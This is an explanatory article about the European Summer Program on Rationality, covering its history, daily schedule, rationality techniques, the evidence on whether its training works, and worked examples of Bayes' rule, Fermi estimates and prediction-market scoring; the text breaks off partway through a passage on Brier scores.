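# What the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) teaches: rationality, mathematics and AI risk

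## ESPR, its model SPARC, and how a camp day is arranged

The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) is a ten-day residential camp in England for mathematically talented students aged 16 to 19. Its main subject is applied rationality, meaning practical methods for forming accurate beliefs and acting on one's goals. Instructors teach these methods through exercises on real problems. Students can also take classes in mathematics, computer science, cognitive science and AI. According to ESPR's *FAQ*, a camp usually has around 30 students, who may come from any country, and a dozen staff. Tuition, meals and lodging are free, and there are scholarships for travel.

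ESPR listed game theory, cryptography, mathematical logic, AI evaluation, argumentation and cognitive science as subjects for 2026. The list in ESPR (2021) was nearly the same, with AI safety and communication styles in place of AI evaluation and argumentation. The difference is weak evidence that the teaching changed, because FABRIC, the Prague nonprofit that runs the camp, still included "styles of communication" in its call for 2026 applicants. ESPR publishes no full syllabus, so the public record of its teaching consists of short lists like these, one example timetable, and a few accounts by people who attended or worked there.

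The staff are a mixed group. In early 2026 ESPR named as camp lead Gavin Leech, who has a PhD in AI and runs a research consultancy. The instructors under him included a family therapist, a former trainer of astronauts, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a software engineer who once got a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One endorsement from outside the camp's own circle is Homerton College's *European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR)*, a listing by a Cambridge college which passes on the recommendation of current students who had attended. (It puts the upper age limit at 20. ESPR itself says 19, and sends 20-year-olds to a sister camp.)

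### From EuroSPARC to FABRIC

The first camp ran in 2016 under the name EuroSPARC. It was inspired by the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a US camp for talented high school students that has run every year since 2012, and the two camps were formally affiliated. In 2017 the organisers changed the name to ESPR and moved into a college near London. Their announcement, *European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR)* (2017), listed the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a US nonprofit that runs rationality workshops, as sponsor. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy described the camp as CFAR's own programme, recommending $340,000 over two years for CFAR to run "its" camp, which was then two weeks long and meant for about 40 students.

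The next grant, of $510,000, was for ESPR itself, which Open Philanthropy said "recently became institutionally independent" from CFAR. The camp's own histories date the change to 2019. PAIR's *FAQs* says that Jan Kulveit became director that year and operations moved to a new legal entity in Prague. (PAIR, the Program on AI and Reasoning, is a more technical camp that the same team started in 2023.) From 2022 the team had the resources to run several camps a year, some outside Europe, and in 2023 it put them all under one name, FABRIC. That autumn FABRIC introduced itself as the team "formerly known as ESPR". Older sources may therefore use "ESPR" for the whole organisation, rather than for the single camp that has the name today.

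FABRIC scheduled the 2026 camp for 26 July to 5 August in a sixteenth-century country mansion in Somerset. ESPR's FAQ gives these dates with the year 2025, apparently by mistake, since the 2025 camp was scheduled for the end of August. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public confirmation that the 2026 camp took place, and no announcement for 2027. The lack of a 2027 announcement means little so far, because although applications for the 2026 camp closed on 12 January, FABRIC accepted them until 16 March the year before.

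### The example day

ESPR publishes a timetable for one example day, which runs from nine in the morning until some time after midnight.

| Time | Session | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Breakfast and "morning meta" | Comments, requests, logistics, a look back at the previous day |
| 09:30 | Bayes | Class on what to do with new information |
| 10:45 | What's stopping you | Class on why able people rarely pursue ambitious goals |
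| 12:00 | Defense against the dark arts | Class on noticing manipulative rhetoric |
| 13:00 | Lunch | |
| 14:30 | Boggle walk | Walk with attention on surprising things in the surroundings |
| 15:45 | Statistical street fighting | Class on misleading uses of statistics |
| 17:00 | Student-led activities | For example frisbee, Go, swing dancing, a debate tournament |
| 18:00 | Time for yourself | |
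| 19:00 | Dinner | |
| 20:00 | Lightning talks | Very short talks |
| 22:00 | Star gazing | |
| 24:00 | Midnight Mathematics | |

At the morning meeting, students can tell the staff what they would like changed. Three optional classes follow, one after another. ESPR describes the camp as having "a couple optional classes each day", so either students normally skip some of these or the example day is fuller than most.

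Students run the activities from five o'clock. Some are recreational and others are more like classes. Published examples include a discussion of the Fermi paradox (why nobody has seen signs of other civilisations in so large a universe) and a session on Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Lightning talks follow dinner. At the 2017 camp these lasted about two minutes each, and staff encouraged every student to give one on any topic. Topics included English tea, Wales and Freud. The timetable gives only the name and hour of Midnight Mathematics.

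Damon Sasi, a family therapist who has taught at these camps since 2017, describes a slightly different day in *Principles and Generators of a Rationality Dojo*. He says classes "only make up the mornings of each day", and the afternoons are unscheduled time in which staff and participants run things like improv or puzzle hunts. The ESPR timetable has two scheduled sessions after lunch, but only Statistical street fighting is a class, because ESPR calls the other, the boggle walk, an activity. Sasi was also describing three camps, ESPR, SPARC and WARP, over eight years, so his account will not fit every day of each. PAIR's description of its typical day agrees with his. The safest reading is that mornings are for classes and that an afternoon class is possible.

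Field trips and guest speakers break the usual pattern a few times per camp. Speakers have included the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson and Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future. Participants once got Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the software Mathematica, to give a talk online. The last day is the most unusual, because the students control the agenda. ESPR does not publish an example of what they have done with it.

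ESPR says alumni consistently report that the classes "aren't the point", and cite the other participants and the atmosphere instead. In its description, the classes "set the tone and provide a starting point". FABRIC similarly wrote in its call for 2026 applicants that "a lot of the juice" comes from being around people who are excited to work out how the world works. Neither statement is supported by numbers, and an organisation that is recruiting has reasons to advertise good company. Still, Nuño Sempere, an alumnus, quoted a similar description in *ESPR-Evaluation Writeup*, a draft from about 2018. It came from another former student, who had returned as a junior counsellor. This student credited particular classes with particular habits (betting, for instance, with reducing overconfidence), but added that many good techniques came "from just interacting with people at espr". By this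 account, the benefits of the classes and the conversations are hard to separate, because the conversations use what the classes taught.

### One organiser's account of 2017

Owen Shen's *Unofficial ESPR Post-mortem* gives a much more detailed account of the August 2017 camp. Shen had been a student at EuroSPARC and returned to work as a counsellor and help with admissions, communications and logistics. The opinions in the post are Shen's own, not ESPR's. Shen warned that it was influencing discussion of the camp rather heavily because it was the only public write-up by anyone who had worked on ESPR.

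Shen cites a survey in which 72% of participants answered 9 or 10 out of 10 when asked how glad they were to have attended. Shen does not give the number who responded.

Shen also gives two rough estimates, based on survey data and first-hand impressions. About 67% of the students, or some 20 people, took something away from the camp. About 17%, or some six, got a lot out of it as an introduction to rationality and to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. The figures are slightly inconsistent, since 20 is 67% of 30 while six is 17% of 35. Elsewhere in the same post, Shen says it is unclear whether participants got much "in the way of concrete takeaways", and that most of the students in the 17% had met these ideas before they arrived. Overall, the students were very happy with the camp, but it is much less certain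 what they learned.

Shen partly blamed the breadth of the curriculum, which in 2017 included sessions on machine learning, cognitive psychology, effective altruism, cryptocurrencies and salsa dancing. Shen argued that a camp's focus is limited, so each added subject takes some away from the others and makes it harder for students to tell which ideas are important. As evidence, Shen noted that students kept saying they had no idea how they would explain ESPR to friends and family at home. Shen thought this was "maybe" a bad sign, since clearly labelled lessons are easier to remember, but people may also hold on more firmly to ideas they struggled to put into words. Shen did not claim to know which effect was larger.

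Another difficulty with this diagnosis is that more than the curriculum had changed. The 2017 students came from a wider range of countries than those of 2016 and had different expectations of how a teacher and a class should behave. When a reader asked why the 2017 camp had lacked some of the spirit of 2016, Shen's simplest answer was that everything that depended on communicating well in English came together less smoothly. That could weaken what students took away from any curriculum. The staff also hadn't agreed on what the camp was for. ESPR launched with a vague mission statement, which let people with conflicting goals sign up, and they ended up debating the camp's values while it was running. Their disagreement may explain some of what Shen called dilution.

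Shen's post also contains a good case for breadth, which is that a student is more likely to find something that resonates at a camp that covers many things. Shen accepted this and faulted the staff only for never telling students that "take what you need" was the right attitude, which would be easy to fix. Shen also believed that most of the benefit to a participant came from just a few events, which differed from person to person, and that staff could seldom predict which ones they would be. Shen concluded that every activity has to be excellent, but the difficulty of prediction also counts in favour of a broad programme, because narrowing it would mean relying on the staff's guesses.

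Other staff also wanted variety for another reason. Shen had wanted the camp to produce people who would work on rationality and effective altruism, but colleagues wanted a more playful camp where students explored many new ideas without staff pressing certain ones on them. A reader of the post made the same objection more sharply. The reader argued that students had come to learn to think more clearly, and that it would be dishonest to use that promise to draw them into a movement. Shen largely agreed, and replied that because of the colleagues' objections, the classes had covered a range of topics in mathematics and psychology, as advertised. A broad curriculum may dilute the takeaways, but it also makes it harder for any one staff member to use the camp for recruiting.

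Shen was more certain about what worked best. ESPR had "still emphasized learning over doing", and the most successful activities were those that students owned. These were the lightning talks and "Social Engineering", in which staff sent students into London to persuade companies to do nice things for them. Students also taught afternoon classes and set one another quests. The outcomes included free lunches, a guest speaker the students had found themselves, and a deep analysis of humour. Shen reasoned that people get better at projects by doing them, and that the camp had left most of this value untapped. These judgments rest on impressions, since Shen reports no ratings for individual activities. The later timetable also makes room for student initiative, with a student-led hour, lightning talks and a last day given over to the students, though no source attributes this to the post-mortem.

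Shen mentions the theory that most of ESPR's value comes simply from putting smart people in one place, but calls it a story "I don't endorse". The theory is easy to confuse with the alumni's remark about the classes.

### How close ESPR is to SPARC

ESPR copied its basic form from SPARC, and the two are still very similar as described. SPARC's funding appeal for its 2026 camp describes a free ten-day programme for roughly 30 talented mathematics and science students, which costs $100,000 to $150,000 a year to run. CFAR also helped organise SPARC at the start, and SPARC now has its own nonprofit.

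Its early aims are on record. For the second camp, in 2013, the instructors expected to keep three teaching objectives from the first:

- mathematical tools for understanding decisions on a world scale, such as basic machine learning and ways to judge a public policy or the efficiency of a charity;
- the skill of noticing standard cognitive biases in one's own decisions and other people's, for example in the choice of a career;
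- practice in productivity and people skills, so that students could join teams working on important problems.

Evan Chen, who attended SPARC in 2013 and 2014 and returned as a counsellor in 2015, described how this looked to a student in *Things SPARC*. The camp had technical classes on topics such as Bayes' theorem, and much softer ones on posture or on finding out why one isn't exercising. In Chen's year, the practical class on expanding one's comfort zone involved learning to climb trees. Chen credited SPARC with perhaps a quarter of the life skills Chen regularly used, and considered the peer group a bigger part of the camp than people realise, which is close to what ESPR's alumni report. In 2018 Chen added a note that SPARC had "changed direction substantially" since 2015, so neither this account nor the 2013 objectives can be relied on to describe the current camp.

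SPARC's *Student life* describes an average day. It starts with breakfast and a morning meta, followed by seminars at nine, ten and eleven. Electives start at one and activities at three, and a speaker series follows dinner. Classes have six to eight students and are mostly discussions. Two rest days break up the programme, with outings and activities that staff and students run.

ESPR's example day has the same structure as SPARC's, including the name of the morning meeting. Both camps teach Bayes' rule and a class called "statistical street fighting", and SPARC's class on noticing one's surroundings sounds similar to ESPR's boggle walk. Both also push students to run things themselves. SPARC students have built a giant origami dragon and a zip line to deliver food between buildings. The visible differences are in the scheduling. SPARC has a regular evening slot for outside speakers, while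 ESPR brings them in a few times per camp. ESPR does not publish class sizes or mention rest days, though it may have rest days.

The subjects taught at the two camps are hard to compare because both publish only samples of their classes, and a subject missing from a sample may still be taught. In 2026 SPARC advertised a markets class by a former trader at the firm Jane Street, and technical classes on type theory, topology and statistics. ESPR's short lists don't include markets, type theory or topology, but the returning student whom Sempere quoted mentioned prediction markets at ESPR, and Midnight Mathematics could include topology. Cryptography is on ESPR's lists but not among SPARC's examples.

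The staff overlap is better documented. Yan Zhang, who directs SPARC, is a senior adviser to ESPR, and Sasi has taught at both. FABRIC and SPARC also jointly run the Wandering Applied Rationality Program (WARP), a camp that alternates between Europe and the United States. Sasi has directed it since 2023 with help from people on both teams. For 2025 he replaced the usual format with a "rationality dojo", which spent up to two days practicing each of four underlying habits, including testing one's own beliefs against reality. He thought these habits were hard to pick up even in a couple of dedicated hours at a workshop. An ordinary ESPR class lasts little more than an hour.

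## Applied rationality techniques

Several of ESPR's techniques also appear in the workshops of CFAR, its first parent organisation. Elizabeth Garret, an instructor listed on ESPR's staff page, used to develop curriculum at CFAR. *Participant Handbook* (Sabien, 2021), a set of notes for people who have attended a CFAR workshop, describes CFAR's versions in detail and has chapters on thirteen core classes. Alumni and staff have publicly said that ESPR or its sister camps taught at least four of these: Units of Exchange, Double Crux, Focusing and comfort zone expansion (the last at SPARC). This doesn't show that ESPR taught the other nine.

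The handbook is also an imperfect guide to the classes it does cover. CFAR wrote it as a refresher for people who had already practised the techniques. In the introduction, CFAR compares learning from the text alone to reading about how to swing a tennis racket. ESPR's instructors may also teach the same ideas differently.

### Putting time, money and effort on one scale

Units of Exchange is a class about the trade-offs people constantly make between time, money, effort, sleep, attention and goodwill, all of which Sabien calls currencies. The method is to list every currency a choice involves, convert them roughly into a common unit, and then check what the conversion left out.

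Recurring losses are especially easy to miss. Sabien gives the example of a shopper choosing between microwaves at $89, $199 and $389. A microwave lasts about nine years, and one that heats food slowly or unevenly might waste an extra hour every month. Sabien puts the eventual loss at "a dozen hours", but an hour a month for nine years is 108 hours. If the $389 model saves this time, the extra $300 over the $89 model comes to less than $3 per hour saved.

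The class also covers diminishing returns, which means that each additional effort usually achieves less than the one before. Someone looking for a plane ticket should keep searching while another ten minutes might save $500, and stop once all the prices look alike. A related idea is arbitrage, which in economics means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. People can do something similar when they notice that they put different amounts of effort into getting the same benefit. Sabien describes a dieter who uses a lot of willpower to refuse homemade cake at a party, then binges on cheap potato chips three days later. Eating some cake would have taken less effort, done about as much harm to the diet as the chips, and been much more enjoyable.

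The following example is an illustration, not class material. A student's bus to school takes 45 minutes each way, and cycling would take 30. Cycling would therefore save half an hour a day, or 95 hours over a school year of 190 days. A used bicycle costs £150, so in the first year the student would pay about £1.60 for each hour saved. That looks like a good price to anyone who could earn £10 an hour by tutoring.

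But if the student reads for an hour a day on the bus, cycling would take away 190 hours of reading a year. If an hour of reading on a bus is worth half an hour of free time, that loss equals 95 hours of free time, which cancels the gain. Sabien's advice to "seek simple comparisons, and mistrust them" applies here, because the decision now depends on things the first calculation ignored, such as exercise, safety and rain.

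Some people find it cold to think about friends in this way, for example by inviting everyone to one party to save time. Sabien replies that people make these trade-offs anyway, and that an overloaded person already gives friends less than they deserve. If some friendships turn out to need more time alone together, the plan can change. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on noticing what a friendship needs, which is harder to measure than a bus journey.

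Sabien gives Units of Exchange the handbook's highest confidence rating, "established and confirmed", because it applies well-tested principles of economics. Evidence for those principles doesn't show that people who take the class go on to make better choices. The former ESPR student quoted in Sempere's *ESPR-Evaluation Writeup* thought Units of Exchange made them less likely to waste time and money, but this is one person's impression.

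### Resolving disagreements and pinning down vague claims

Double Crux is a method for two people who disagree and both want to find out what is true. A crux is a belief that, if someone changed their mind about it, would also change their mind about the main question. The two people first state their disagreement concretely enough to check. Each then looks for their own cruxes and shares them. Together they look for a double crux, a claim they disagree about that is a crux for both of them. They then set aside the original question and investigate that claim, which is usually narrower. If it is still too hard to settle, they look for a crux on which it depends.

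Suppose, in an example that again isn't from any class, that Ana wants her school to ban phones at lunch and Ben opposes the idea. Ana thinks a ban would make pupils talk to each other more, and she would give up the idea if it didn't. Ben expects pupils to sneak off and use their phones elsewhere, but he would support a ban that got people talking. Their double crux is whether a ban would increase conversation at lunch. To test this, the school could ban phones at lunch for two weeks and compare the number of tables where people are talking with the number in two ordinary weeks.

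The technique only works if people name their real cruxes. If Ben's main objection is that a school has no right to control pupils' free time, counting tables won't persuade him, and the two of them need to discuss that objection instead. Someone who mainly wants to win has a reason to hide the belief their case depends on.

The same former student described a simpler habit at ESPR, which was to keep asking people for examples. In the student's view, this stops people from "hiding behind abstract terms" and pretending to understand things they don't. If someone argues that schools should teach critical thinking, a listener can ask for one lesson that would teach it, and if the speaker can't think of one, they have found a gap in their idea.

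At the sister camp WARP, Damon Sasi had participants practise paraphrasing for a similar reason. As he explains in *Principles and Generators of a Rationality Dojo*, he called on people at random to repeat in their own words what someone had just said, and they then found out whether they had got it right. He told them he didn't expect them to remember everything. Sasi regards this as a small experiment in which the listener can immediately test a belief about what the speaker meant.

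### Bottlenecks, surprises and manipulation

ESPR says that students in the class "What's stopping you" look at examples of people who identified their bottleneck, then get tools for checking whether they have one too. ESPR doesn't describe the tools.

CFAR has a similar exercise called the Hamming question, after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who was notorious at Bell Laboratories for asking colleagues what the most important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. In the general version, Sabien has readers ask what the most important problem is in some part of their life and what keeps them from working on it. Another CFAR exercise starts with smaller problems, as participants write a "bugs list" of everything in their lives they would like to fix. CFAR's *sample schedule* puts this an hour after the opening session starts, and Sasi has used bug lists in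 his own workshops. There is no public evidence that ESPR's class uses either exercise, though both would suit it.

To boggle is to stop at something familiar and ask how it works until the easy answers run out. ESPR's examples of what students might wonder about on the Boggle walk are a discoloured patch on a wall, a flower much larger than its neighbours, and how anyone worked out how to mass-produce chairs. Sabien explains the idea with the sentence "the Earth revolves around the Sun". Most people can finish it without thinking, but the fact took centuries of work to discover, and few could say much about what it means. The walk may show students which of their explanations were only phrases, though it won't supply better ones.

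ESPR's class on manipulative rhetoric, "Defense against the dark arts", uses fairly mundane cases, such as a car salesperson who claims that a deal is only valid until the end of the day. The deadline leaves the buyer less time to compare prices and provides no information about the car. A buyer who notices the pressure can ask whether the deal would still look good after a night's sleep. Some deadlines are real, so noticing pressure is a reason to check the claim, not proof that the seller is lying.

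### Feelings as a source of information

Focusing is a technique, developed by the psychologist Eugene Gendlin, for putting a vague feeling into words. CFAR's *Rationality Reading List* recommends his book as a way to discover beliefs that are hard to reach by analysis. The technique is based on the idea that people know many things they can't easily state. Sabien gives the example of riding a bicycle, a skill that verbal instructions barely convey.

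Sasi breaks Focusing into four steps:

1. Notice a "felt sense", a bodily sensation that comes with a thought or situation.
2. Find a "handle" for it, such as a word or image that gives one a grip on the feeling.
3. Make explicit guesses about what the feeling is about, and check each one against the feeling to see whether it fits.
4. Work out what the guess that fits says about what one feels and why.

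In Sasi's example of Focusing, everyone at a meeting is excited about a plan, but one person has an uneasy flutter in the stomach. After trying several explanations, they realise that the plan assumes suppliers will be flexible, which doesn't match past experience. They still hesitate to speak, and notice tension in their shoulders. In a second round of Focusing, they find that they are afraid of making a colleague look bad. They can then decide whether that fear is reasonable and how to raise the problem.

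Finding a guess that fits the feeling helps explain the feeling, but it doesn't show that the guess is true. The suppliers might be flexible this time, and the way to find out is to ask them. Sasi accepts that such impressions are often misleading or overconfident, and argues only that ignoring them throws information away. He also says that people vary in how often they have felt senses, though some who thought they had none learned to notice them.

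Sasi's class "Emotions Make Sense" extends this to unwanted emotions. He asks students to pick one and spend three minutes working out why it might exist. One prompt is to imagine what would go wrong in a film about a character who has lost that emotion. Another is to consider what the emotion might reveal about the student. For example, someone who is anxious about one job interview and calm about another may care more about the first or feel less prepared for it. Sasi doesn't claim that people should always act on their emotions.

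One objection is that people often already know they care about the interview, and the anxiety only makes them stammer and forget things. Sasi answers that the physical reaction may have been useful to our ancestors. He suggests, for instance, that slightly damp hands grip wood and rock better than dry ones, but admits that this could be a just-so story. Even if it is true, it doesn't help the person in the interview much. The exercise seems most useful when students learn something new from the emotion.

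Another of his classes at the camps, "Philosophy of Therapy", shares its title with an essay he published under the pen name DaystarEld. *Philosophy of Therapy* (DaystarEld, 2020) describes therapy as helping people get unstuck, and divides its methods into four schools. Psychoanalytic therapists look for the origins of a problem in the client's past. Behaviourists use rewards, punishments and associations to change what the client does in future. Existential therapists ask what the client feels and needs now, and systemic therapists study the family or other group in which the problem occurs.

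The essay applies these to an invented client named Marge, who is unhappy because her husband spends hours every day on model trains, though he still works, sleeps, eats and sees his friends. A psychoanalytic therapist might ask whether her father was distant too. A behaviourist could help her connect the trains with pleasant experiences of her own, while an existential therapist would explore which of her needs aren't being met. A systemic therapist would say the marriage itself isn't working for her, so it matters little which spouse is the "patient". Each framing gives Marge something different to try, and Sasi thinks people can use this even without a therapist.

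Readers of the essay disagreed about how well therapy works. One said there was little evidence that talking to a therapist is better than talking to a trusted friend. Sasi asked for a source, but agreed that many therapists are bad and that friends are enough for most problems. Others brought up the "dodo bird verdict", the claim that all empirically supported therapies work about equally well. One reader pointed out that this is a different claim, because therapies could be equally good and still better than a friend. If the verdict is right, though, the choice of frame may matter less than the essay suggests. DaystarEld doubts the verdict, but considers a good relationship with the therapist more important than any particular method.

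### Does the training work?

Sempere, a former ESPR student and junior counsellor, spent several months in 2018 studying how to measure the camp's effect. There was almost no direct evidence, so Sempere turned to CFAR's studies of its own workshops, expecting the two programmes to succeed or fail for similar reasons.

The most rigorous of these was CFAR's 2015 longitudinal study, which compared participants before and after a workshop. CFAR most prominently displayed a rise in life satisfaction of 0.17 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the group to being more satisfied than about 57% of it. This improvement is small, and it is in life satisfaction rather than clear thinking.

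The study had no control group of similar people who did not attend. CFAR said it would have had to find people who wanted to come and then forbid them to. It tried to make up for this with statistical methods. In a longer draft, *On an RCT for ESPR*, Sempere judged the study about as rigorous as one can be without a randomised controlled trial (RCT), in which chance decides who gets the training, so the two groups should otherwise be alike on average.

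It is hard to tell what caused a change without a control group. People may sign up for a workshop when their lives are going unusually badly, and would have recovered anyway. Teenagers also mature a great deal in a year. Teaching slides from MIT's Poverty Action Lab, which compared different ways of evaluating the same programme, alarmed Sempere. Some methods gave an effect four or five times as large as an RCT did, and others gave one about as large in the opposite direction. An error like that could easily account for all of CFAR's 0.17.

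CFAR later moved towards case studies and profiles of former participants, which Sempere considered even weaker evidence. These relied on people's estimates of how their lives would have gone without CFAR, which is very hard to know, and those people were often sympathetic to CFAR. One of the three organisations in the case studies, Arbital, had since failed. Sempere didn't count this heavily against CFAR, because an energetic participant founding a project had never been strong evidence for it. ESPR's success stories have the same weakness, since the camp picks exceptionally bright students who would probably do well anyway.

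To show how little testimonials prove, Sempere compared CFAR with Nonviolent Communication, a method for talking about feelings and needs that also has a plausible theory and a great many enthusiastic testimonials. A review of 13 studies of the method found seven with a control group, but none of those assigned people at random. Sempere thought it quite likely that Nonviolent Communication courses, at about $3,000, were not much more effective than the $15 book. Sempere thought better of ESPR, calling the reasoning behind it "fundamentally solid", but would still have been uncomfortable recommending, on the existing evidence, that it expand.

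Sempere's answer to CFAR's problem was to admit people at random for either this year or the next. Nobody who wants to come is turned away for good, and those waiting serve as the control group. This works well for CFAR but is more awkward for ESPR, where a 19-year-old would be too old by the following summer. The comparison also ends once the second group attends, so it can't detect effects on careers that take years to appear.

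The camp's small size is a bigger obstacle. Sempere calculated that even if every participant and 60 unsuccessful applicants answered a survey every year, after four years the study would still not have enough statistical power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Power is the chance that a study detects a real effect, and researchers usually want at least 80%.

Some rough arithmetic shows why. Suppose that 30 campers and 60 other applicants take part each year, which gives groups of 120 and 240 after four years. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the difference between the groups, is then

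√(1/120 + 1/240) ≈ 0.11 standard deviations.

By the usual 5% test, a result has to be about twice the standard error, or 0.22, to be significant. If the true effect were 0.2, the result would be significant only about 43% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take nearly 300 campers, or about ten years of camps. Surveying both groups beforehand would reduce the error somewhat, but detecting an effect as small as CFAR's 0.17 would take even more people.

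Larger effects are easier to detect, and Sempere thought three years would be enough to detect one large enough to justify ESPR's cost of more than $150,000 a year, or roughly $5,000 per student. By the same arithmetic, that effect would have to be about 0.36 standard deviations. Sempere wanted the organisers to decide in advance what they would measure and how large an effect would justify the cost, and suggested including SPARC after a trial run.

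A cheaper experiment would have been to record the classes, send them to bright students and answer their questions. Some CFAR instructors believed that teaching in person was much more effective, perhaps partly because of a small randomised trial in 2012, but Sempere could not find any published results from it. No randomised trial of ESPR seems to have appeared since. Sempere had worried that if a funder like Open Philanthropy accepts weak evidence now, a camp has little reason to spend years collecting better evidence.

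## Probability, forecasting, mathematics and computer science

ESPR's Bayes class begins with some brief theory about what a perfectly rational agent would do with new information, and then turns to uses in real life. ESPR gives the example of a medical test, and how much a positive or negative result says about the chance of having the disease. The tool for this is Bayes' rule:

P(D | +) = P(+ | D) × P(D) / P(+)

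P(D) is the probability that someone has the disease before they take the test. P(+ | D) is the probability of a positive result if they have it, and P(+) is the overall probability of a positive result, counting people with and without the disease. The rule combines these to give P(D | +), the probability that someone who tests positive has the disease.

ESPR doesn't publish the numbers its instructors use, so the following ones are an illustration. Suppose 1% of people have the disease, the test detects 90% of cases, and 9% of healthy people test positive anyway. Then

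P(D | +) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99) ≈ 0.09.

This is easier to see with 1,000 people. Ten of them are ill, and nine of those test positive. About 89 of the 990 healthy people also test positive. Only nine of the 98 positive results, or about 9%, come from people who are ill. Anyone who expected 90% has confused the chance that an ill person tests positive with the chance that a person who tests positive is ill. A negative result is much more informative here, since only about one in 900 people who get one is ill.

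The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before the test, the odds of disease are 1 to 99. A positive result is ten times as likely in an ill person as in a healthy one (90% against 9%), so the odds become 10 to 99. A second positive result would make them 100 to 99, slightly better than even, but only if the two tests' errors are independent. If something harmless in a patient's blood causes one false positive, it will probably cause another.

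### Statistical street fighting

This class is about how people can use statistics to tell very different stories without saying anything false. ESPR says it covers the more common "tools of misdirection and stat-massaging" and how to avoid using them by accident. ESPR doesn't name the tools, but a standard one is to run many tests and report only the one that gave the desired result.

Suppose a researcher tests whether each of 20 foods affects exam marks, and in fact none does. At the usual 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 correctly find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false positive. The researcher can then announce a "significant" link between blueberries and marks. Every number in the announcement will be true, but it will mislead readers because it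 omits the other 19 tests.

One remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With a threshold of 0.25% for each food, the chance of any false positive falls to just under 5%, though real effects also become harder to detect. Another is to repeat the blueberry test on new students. If the first result was a false positive, the repeat has only a 5% chance of being positive too. Both remedies depend on knowing how many tests there were, and an honest researcher can lose count. Someone who looks separately at boys, girls, each age group and each school subject may have run 20 tests without thinking of them as separate tests.

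### Rough estimates, bets and markets

In August 2022 ESPR held a Fermithon, a tournament in making rough numerical estimates. *Introduction to Fermi estimates* (Sempere, 2022) contains notes from the class that prepared students for it. The method is to split a quantity into factors that are easier to guess, then multiply them. Sempere recommended Fermi estimates as practice in building models of the world, because people can often look up the answer afterwards, but thought the method was probably most useful when they can't.

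Students spent most of the class making estimates and discussing them. One question was how many people in the UK had covid that day. Sempere guessed between 0.1% and 5% of the population, or 67,000 to 3.4 million people. Students' guesses ranged from 130,000 to two million. Sempere then tried to check the answer by working backwards from reported deaths, and got 30,000 to 680,000. A reader later pointed out that official random surveys had found about 1.3 million cases, which was inside Sempere's first range but above the range from the more elaborate calculation.

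| Question | Sempere's range | Answer found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| People in the UK with covid | 67,000 to 3.4 million | 1.3 million |
| Years lived by all Soviet citizens together | 4 to 22 billion | About 14.8 billion |
| Cost of one ESPR camp | $70,000 to $710,000 | Probably about $170,000 |
| Members of the Chinese Communist Party | 5 to 30 million | 96 to 100 million |
| US defence budget | $310 to $860 billion | $715 billion |
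| Daily viewers of the television host Tucker Carlson | 3.6 to 25 million | About 3 million |

Four of these six ranges contain the answer. Sempere calls the last one a 90% range. If all six were 90% ranges, a well-calibrated person would expect to get five or six right but would still get four or fewer about 11% of the time, so six questions are too few to show overconfidence. Splitting up a question doesn't help with parts that people forget. Students guessed that the camp cost $50,000 to $150,000, and some had forgotten about staff, food or common rooms.

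Sempere also sketched a proof that splitting improves estimates. It treats each guess as lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Multiplying guesses adds their logarithms. If each of n logarithms has mean m and standard deviation s, their sum has mean n × m and standard deviation √n × s, so the standard deviation shrinks relative to the mean as n grows. Sempere defends the ratio of standard deviation to mean as a measure of error because it doesn't depend on the units. That is true for lengths but not for their logarithms, since changing metres to centimetres adds a constant to each logarithm, which changes the mean but not the standard deviation.

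The √n is still useful for deciding whether to split a question into parts. Suppose someone's guesses are typically off by a factor of 2. If they multiply four independent guesses, the result is typically off by a factor of 2^√4, or 4. If all four errors went in the same direction, it would be off by a factor of 16. Splitting the question into four is therefore worthwhile if a direct guess would typically be off by more than a factor of 4.

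Sempere multiplied ranges instead of single best guesses, and explained why using the number of intelligent species in the universe as an example. Students' answers ranged from "0 to 1" up to 0.4 trillion. Multiplying one best guess for each factor can give a large number of civilisations, which leads to the Fermi paradox. Sempere cites the paper *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, which used full ranges and found about a 40% chance that humans are alone in the observable universe.

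Students also practised forecasting by making predictions about the camp. Sempere's undated handout *Prediction Markets in ESPR* describes a market run on a sheet of paper. One person writes down a starting probability for an event, and anyone who disagrees writes a new one underneath. One example is whether anyone would complete a novella of at least 10,000 words during camp. ESPR apparently ran these markets in at least two years, because the handout mentions that the previous year's winner had gone around asking people to do push-ups when a question was about push-ups.

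A player who changes the probability from b to q receives

5 × log₂(q / b) tokens,

where q and b are the probabilities of whatever actually happened. Doubling the probability of the right outcome earns five tokens and halving it loses five, while copying the previous player earns nothing. The purpose of the logarithm is to make honesty pay. If the reward were simply q², a player who thought an event was 60% likely would expect 0.28 points for writing 60%, but 0.6 for writing 100%. With the logarithm, a player who believes p expects the most tokens from writing exactly p.

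This rule heavily penalises extreme confidence in a wrong forecast. A player who moves a market from 50% to 99% gains 4.9 tokens if the event happens and loses 28.2 if it doesn't. Moving it only to 90% would gain 4.2 or lose 11.6. Choosing 99% over 90% makes sense only for a player who is at least 96% sure. Other players can also profit when two overconfident people disagree. If one keeps moving the market to 99% and the other to 1%, a third player who resets it to 50% after each move gains about 23 tokens from each pair of resets, whether or not the event happens.

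The returning student quoted in *On an RCT for ESPR* thought betting reduced overconfidence, and Damon Sasi's *Principles and Generators of a Rationality Dojo* gives reasons why it might. According to Sasi, a bet makes people separate what they believe from what they would like to believe. They have to agree on exactly what would settle the question, and a loss is hard to explain away. Sasi thinks reputation works as well as money if people care about it.

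### Evidence that people can learn to forecast

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. It runs from 0, the best score, to 2, the worst. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) gives the example of a forecaster who says that one of two outcomes is 75% likely. If that outcome occurs, the score is

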